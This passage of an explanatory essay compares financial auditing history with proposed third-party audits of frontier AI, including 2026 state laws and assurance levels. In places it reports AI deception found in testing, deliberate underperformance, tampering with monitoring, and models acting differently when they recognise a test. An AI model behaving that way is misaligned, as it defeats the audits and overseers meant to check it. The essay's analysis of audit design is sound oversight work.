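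The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, draws a more hopeful lesson from Andersen in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It argues that audit firms stake their reputations on every opinion, because a single fraud can destroy them. KPMG's survival suggests that this threat is weaker for a firm that clients cannot easily replace. Few organisations can examine a frontier AI model in depth, so a body overseeing AI auditors could struggle from the start to make closure a credible threat. It would need lesser penalties, such as barring individual auditors or making a firm pay to have its audit redone.

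### The fight over the PCAOB

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by about 9%, after the budget had risen 40% between 2022 and 2025. It also required staff cuts, and in January 2026 it named a new board. Henry writes that the SEC replaced all the members, but according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, one member, a former head of inspections, stayed. By July 2026 a large law firm was telling audit firms that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

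The Cato Institute's writer would still move the PCAOB into the SEC, which would give Congress control of the PCAOB's budget and make it follow the rules that bind federal agencies. The writer complains that the PCAOB's 2025 budget was larger than that of the regulator of the entire US derivatives market, and that its chair is also its chief executive and the only person who can call a board meeting. Minor offences, such as filing forms late, made up about 27% of its enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025, but only 6% of the fines.

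The writer also wants inspectors to focus on firms' quality-control systems and reopen fewer audits where those systems work. This would save money, but it depends on inspectors recognising a working system without checking many of the firm's audits.

Henry shares some of these complaints, including the one about minor offences, but concludes that the PCAOB needs more protection from politics, not less. She counts three changes of leadership in under ten years, each with new priorities. Moving the PCAOB into the SEC would expose it further to such changes. The levy on public companies protects it from audit firms but not from the SEC, so a change of government can still weaken it within a year.

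### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors." It would set baseline standards, check that auditors comply, grant and revoke credentials, and fine offenders or refer them for enforcement. Government would have final approval over its standards. As a private body, it could pay more than the civil service, which matters when the industry it oversees competes for the same people.

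Rigid standards for AI audits encourage box-ticking and go out of date within months, but loose ones let developers shop around for a lenient opinion. Brundage and colleagues therefore want fixed goals and flexible methods. They also suggest that an inspector could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, then compare the conclusions. This would be stricter than a PCAOB inspection, which examines the first auditor's evidence, but it would cost much more, and the developer would have to give auditors access to its systems twice.

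The proposal includes safeguards against capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it should control. Many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The body would have several funding sources and publish its rules on conflicts of interest. Several governments would endorse its standards and could appoint and remove board members. The paper appeared in the same month that the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board, and sharing appointments among governments would make such a replacement harder. But fines and bans need legal force in each country, and a government may be reluctant to grant it to a board it doesn't control.

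Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on the quality of audits. One measure would be how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. But if AI companies provide much of the money for these reports, the people who write them will depend on the industry just as its auditors do. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models and would gain from a larger market for audits.

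Governments could instead do some of the audits themselves. Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine audit regimes in other industries and recommended dividing the work. Public bodies would take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight would examine company governance and security, and test models from the outside. Stein and colleagues based this division on the scale of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of checking developers' claims. Public bodies might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. They would not have to win clients, but their budgets and leaders would be as exposed to politics as the PCAOB's.

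### The laws and bills of 2026

Three states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and members of Congress proposed a fourth scheme:

| Law or bill | Who may audit | Who vouches for the auditor | What it lacks compared with the PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The developer that hires it | Accreditation, inspection and a body to write standards |
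| California SB 813 | Any auditor, but only those the state designates are independent verification organisations (IVOs) | A state agency | Routine inspection and fines |
| California AB 1405 | From 2029, only registered auditors | Nobody, since registration is not an endorsement | Routine inspection and a test of competence on entry |
| Virginia HB 797 | No rule yet | Nobody yet | All four powers, as it only orders a study |
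| Federal FRONTIER Act, July text | Any competent third party for compliance audits, and licensed IVOs for judging the largest developers' safeguards | The developer for the former, the Commerce Department for the latter | Any explicit duty to inspect finished work |

Illinois was the first state to require AI audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, they must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and are following it. Developers may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. They must publish the report within 30 days but may redact trade secrets and security details, and the state receives the redacted version.

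The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, that phrase refers to an established body of rules, but AI safety has no equivalent. The audit provisions do not assign any public body to approve auditors or review their files. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The threat of penalties may make developers comply, but if a developer hires a careless auditor, both could miss a violation.

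California instead began with rules for auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. Applicants propose their own tests and methods and may charge the companies they assess. The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO. A developer facing a lawsuit may cite an audit in its defence, but the audit is not conclusive.

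The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they would help decide who can audit their employers. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) records that the bill came from Fathom, an organisation that also has a co-author on the Brundage paper.

From 2029, AB 1405 will make it illegal for unregistered auditors to sell or carry out audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. To register, an auditor must supply details such as its certifications and working procedures, but doesn't have to pass a test. It may not audit its own work, and must keep its evidence for ten years. The agency that registers auditors can investigate complaints and then remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Complaints work badly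 when only the auditor and a satisfied client know that an audit was poor, although the law protects whistleblowers at audit firms. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the final text and earlier versions.

Legislators also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of an audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit. Licensed accountants can meet the law's independence rules by following their profession's independence rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

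The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members could have to pay for audits, called AB 1405 premature. According to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal, its witness argued that nobody had objective standards for judging AI auditors, and that a registry without them would lead to uneven or questionable audits and create distrust. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports part of this argument, noting that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Supporters also had interests, including BABL AI, which sells AI audits and backed an early version of the bill, according to Werner's *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (2025), published on the company's own site.

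Money will affect how much checking California can do. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of running an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year. Virginia's legislature set aside $25,000 for a study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) asked for a report by November 2026 on whether to create a framework for independent verification organizations and, if so, whether a state agency could license them.

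The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give an overseer the most power. Its July text would require a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, done by a third party that needs no licence. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire an IVO licensed by an under secretary of commerce. The compliance audit would check whether the developer follows its own plan, and the IVO would judge whether that plan and the developer's safeguards are adequate. The IVO would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold or redact the findings.

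The bill would require the under secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The PCAOB, by contrast, judges auditors mainly on whether they gathered enough evidence. Judging IVOs on outcomes gives them a strong reason to report problems, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could keep its licence for years. Routine inspections could catch it earlier. The bill requires rules on licensing and conflicts of interest but does not list inspections, though it leaves room to add them.

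AVERI, the research institute where Miles Brundage works and which campaigns for AI audits, praised the bill's auditing provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Germer (2026) was less satisfied, arguing in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. His article appeared in a trade publication for accountants, who could compete for AI audit work. The sponsors have since revised the bill, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

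## What an audit can and cannot establish

Inspections and penalties can make auditors follow their standards, but a clean opinion provides less assurance than many readers assume. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the US standard on auditors' general responsibilities, requires only reasonable assurance. Auditors obtain it by reducing audit risk, the risk of approving accounts that contain a material misstatement.

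Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement multiplied by the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. If 20% of similar companies have materially wrong accounts and the tests miss one case in four, the audit risk is 5%. The PCAOB sets no acceptable figure and nobody can measure either chance precisely, so in practice auditors use the formula mainly as a reason to test more where a client looks riskier.

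Materiality also depends on judgement. Many auditors used to ignore errors below 5% of profit. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts 5% as a starting point but rejects it as the only test. In its example, errors overstate earnings per share by 2 cents, or 4%, so a company that earned 50 cents reports 52. If analysts had expected 51, the errors would hide the company's failure to meet their forecast. The bulletin lists this among the reasons to treat a small error as material, along with turning a loss into a profit and raising managers' pay.

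Whether an error seems small also depends on the figure it is compared with. Andersen's chief executive told Congress in 2001 that the firm had let Enron leave out $51 million of corrections in 1997 because they came to less than 8% of "normalized" earnings. Those corrections were nearly half of the profit Enron reported that year.

### The expectation gap

The expectation gap is the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to do. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), by the international accountancy body ACCA, traces the term to 1974. Its survey covered 11,000 people in eleven countries, not including the United States, and only 34% picked the correct description of an auditor's role. That figure may exaggerate the public's ignorance, since one wrong answer differed from the correct one mainly in saying that auditors "verify" the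 accounts instead of giving an opinion on them. But 55% agreed that companies would not fail if auditors did their job, and 35% expected auditors to detect and report any fraud.

ACCA attributes the expectation gap partly to public misunderstanding, but also to auditors who fall short of their own standards and to public demand for work that no standard requires. It rejects the profession's old habit of blaming the whole gap on public ignorance.

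Audits have the most trouble with fraud. US auditors must seek reasonable assurance that accounts are free of material misstatement from fraud as well as from error, a duty restated in the SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*. Yet they are seldom the first to find fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases by an association of fraud examiners, found that tips exposed 43% of them. Frauds in financial statements lasted a median of two years, long enough to span a yearly audit. In the association's 2022 edition, outside audits were the first to detect only 4% of cases. Most of these cases were thefts by employees, often too small to be material, so the 4% figure understates how well auditors can detect false accounts. It also leaves out any fraud that the prospect of an audit deterred.

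### Wirecard, Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank

Wirecard was a German payments company in the country's leading share index, and Ernst & Young had approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 Ernst & Young refused to sign the latest accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the balance sheet, that Wirecard claimed to hold in the Philippines. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days. According to the Financial Times, the auditors had for several earlier years relied on papers from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about money supposedly held there. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined Ernst & Young €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new clients of public interest, such as listed companies.

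The Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not apply to Wirecard because it was a German company listed in Frankfurt, but the Act's independence rules would not have exposed the missing money. An auditor with no ties to a client can still accept a forged document. The remedy is to get evidence that the client has not handled.

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, was subject to the Act. It regularly borrowed through repos, in which a bank sells securities and agrees to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan, so the securities stay on the balance sheet along with the debt. In what it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received and argued that this made the deal a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the quarter ended, then borrowed again to buy the securities back.

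Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reported in 2010 that the transfers had removed about $50 billion from Lehman's balance sheet in the second quarter of 2008. Lehman reported net leverage, a ratio of assets to equity, of 12.1 instead of 13.9. Under an internal threshold, a change of 0.1 was material. Lehman had failed to get a legal opinion that the transfers were sales under American law, and relied instead on a British law firm's opinion that they were sales under English law.

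Ernst & Young, Lehman's auditor, maintained that the accounts followed the rules. Valukas thought the accounts could mislead readers even if each transfer qualified as a sale, so he did not need to decide whether Ernst & Young was right. He also found that the auditors had not told Lehman's audit committee about an employee's warning. Stricter independence requirements might have made them more willing to speak up, but could not have settled what the accounting rule allowed.

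Silicon Valley Bank is different because its published accounts already contained the most important warning. KPMG gave them a clean opinion on 24 February 2023, and regulators closed the bank 14 days later. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, so about $15 billion of losses did not reduce its reported equity of $16 billion. However, the notes to the accounts gave the bonds' market value. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank could no longer wait for the bonds to mature.

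US auditors must warn readers if they substantially doubt that a company can survive the coming year, and KPMG gave no such warning. Its critics think it should have, although a warning might itself have started the run. Either way, an opinion that accounts are fair does not certify that the business is sound. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a developer followed its safety plan even if the plan was bad.

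### From principles to claims that outsiders can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) counted more than 80 AI organisations that had published statements of principles. Outsiders could rarely tell whether these organisations kept to their principles, because the principles were vague and the evidence was inside the companies. The paper therefore asks developers to make verifiable claims, which are specific enough to be false and can be checked against evidence. For example, a developer could claim that nobody can extract users' records from its model, instead of saying that it values privacy.

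Verification would also help developers deal with one another, because a company that cannot tell whether its rivals are taking precautions has a reason to cut its own for fear of falling behind. Publishing everything would expose trade secrets and help people misuse the systems, so the paper proposes giving auditors private access and letting them report whether developers' claims are accurate.

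The 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues recommended only that a coalition of developers, policymakers and civil society groups set up a task force to study how to conduct and pay for third-party audits, which systems to start with, and how to protect intellectual property. They doubted that a single licence could cover such a varied field, and wanted private audits to complement government regulation. Several of the lead authors worked at OpenAI, which would itself have been subject to such audits. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified.

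### Comfort, and three layers of audit

In *Auditing of AI* (2023), Jakob Mökander, a researcher at Oxford, looks to the history of financial audits for guidance. He dates the modern audit to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give shareholders audited accounts. Until the 1980s, auditors mainly checked past transactions against a fixed standard. They then began to assess how companies manage risk and advise them on managing it better.

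Mökander borrows the phrase "ritual of verification" from the accounting scholar Michael Power, who argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits mainly produce comfort. Mökander sees some value in this because regular and open procedures can help parties with competing interests trust one another, but Power worried that the ritual could replace real scrutiny. Audits gave Wirecard's investors false comfort for ten years, so the trust an audit creates is only worth having if its checks could have produced an unfavorable result.

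Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, set out what those checks might be. They distinguish compliance audits, which compare a company or system with a fixed standard, from risk audits, which ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong. Compliance audits alone will not do for language models, they argue, because standards are immature and a general model has too many uses. They propose three layers:

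- A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, records and allocation of responsibility.
- A model audit tests the model before release, for example for truthfulness, robustness to unusual inputs and leaks of training data.
- An application audit examines a product built on the model, including its purpose and its effects on people over time.

Governance, model and application audits each depend on the results of the others. For a medical chatbot built on a general model, the governance audit would check whether the developer had defined permitted uses, and the model audit would measure how often the model gives false answers. The application audit would then check whether medical advice was a permitted use, whether the product allowed for the known error rate, and what happened to patients.

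Measurement is the weakest part. The TruthfulQA test reduces truthfulness to a score on 817 questions, and Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do well on it and still be unreliable in a specialised field. They also leave open who should carry out the audits.

### Four levels of assurance

The three layers set out what to examine but not how sure an auditor can be of the result. For that, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in 2026:

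| Level | Typical work | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of testing one system from outside, plus some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in safeguards | Hidden abilities, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of deeper testing, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of tests, and practice that departs from policy | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
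| AAL-3, high | Several years of full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

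They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable, AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The cost estimates are loose and look low compared with the roughly $25 million Enron paid Andersen for auditing in a single year.

The names of the assurance levels could create a new expectation gap. AAL-2's "moderate assurance" sounds close to the "reasonable assurance" of a financial audit, but an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, while a financial auditor is not allowed to assume that managers are honest. Brundage and colleagues separate audits that make this assumption from those that don't because financial audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud. They conclude that an AI audit should either state which kinds of deception it excludes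 or have unusually deep access, rigorous tests and strong penalties for misrepresentation.

Their appendix on financial auditing contains three other lessons. Common reporting standards let readers compare very different companies. AI auditing will have to grow much faster than financial auditing did, so it will probably depend heavily on automation. Auditors should owe a duty to AI users and the wider public as well as to the client.

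An auditor can also assess one product correctly and still misjudge the company. Testing a well-protected public chatbot reveals little about an internal model with fewer restrictions, and good filters offer no protection against a thief who copies the model and runs it without them. The 2026 paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

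### A system card as a set of accounts

The same appendix compares a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards, to a financial statement. It treats safety and security measures as internal controls. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, shows how this could work:

| What Anthropic reported | An AAL-1 audit | An AAL-2 audit |
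|---|---|---|
| In a trial of planning to acquire biological weapons, people using the model scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet | Run separate biology tests and accept Anthropic's description of the trial | Examine records of the trial and repeat a sample of Anthropic's other tests |
| Apollo Research found so much deception in an early version that it advised against release, but later training largely fixed the problem | Test the versions that Anthropic supplies | Check for deliberate underperformance and confirm that customers get the version tested |
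| Filters block dangerous requests about biological and other weapons | Try to get past the filters, and test the model without them | Attack them for longer and check that the same filters protect the public product |
| Anthropic released the model under stricter security | Read a summary and interview key staff | Inspect records of the release decision, interview several teams and look for basic security failures |

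The trial result and the account of Apollo's findings are part of the "financial statement", while the filters and security are "internal controls". The PCAOB requires separate opinions on the two when an auditor examines both, and AI auditors would have good reason to do the same, because a card can be accurate or careless whether the filter it describes is strong or weak.

Materiality would need a new definition. Anthropic used the stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, so even a small percentage error in the trial result would be material if it could have changed that decision. The comparison is weakest on completeness, because accounting rules specify what a balance sheet must include, whereas Anthropic largely chose which tests to run and report. An auditor who checked only the figures in the card could miss a danger that nobody had tested for.

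### Where the analogy weakens

Mökander warns that an analogy can carry assumptions into a field where they don't hold. Comparing AI audits to financial audits, for example, can suggest that AI auditors have settled criteria. Accountants have detailed rules for recording a sale, but AI researchers still disagree about how to measure truthfulness, let alone how much risk is acceptable. Yet Parliament required audits in 1844, long before modern accounting standards existed, and Lehman could still exploit those standards more than a century later. AI auditors can begin by checking developers' specific claims, but that gives developers a reason to claim less, so somebody else will eventually have to set minimum criteria.

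Timing is a more practical difficulty. A company closes its books once a year, but a developer can change a model, its filters or the tools it can use at any time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that findings may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose matching the timing of checks to the pace of change, with yearly or half-yearly reviews of governance, fresh reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of the product itself. Findings would lapse when the conditions they depended on no longer held. This is a good approach in principle, but it requires permanent access that developers do not yet routinely give.

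Financial audits, like AI audits, deal partly with the future, because accounts are full of forecasts, from the losses a bank expects on its loans to Enron's estimates of energy prices decades ahead. Accountants can check a forecast of loan losses against a long record of loans that went bad, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. An AI auditor can still test whether a safeguard works today, which is a narrower question than whether the model will ever cause a disaster.

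Investors who lose money on false accounts can sue the auditor, and Ernst & Young paid $99 million in 2013 to settle claims by Lehman's investors. The threat to auditors is limited, because under the main US law against securities fraud investors must show that the auditor acted knowingly or recklessly, not just carelessly. Someone harmed by an AI system may never have heard of its auditor, and could struggle to prove that a better audit would have prevented the harm. Legislators could give such people a right to sue, or let a public official act for them.

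An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to look for deliberate underperformance. A ledger doesn't change depending on who reads it, but the people who keep it know when an auditor is coming, so auditors ask banks to confirm balances directly. AI auditors could compare test results with records of ordinary use and study the model's internal workings, but neither method is yet as reliable as a bank's confirmation.
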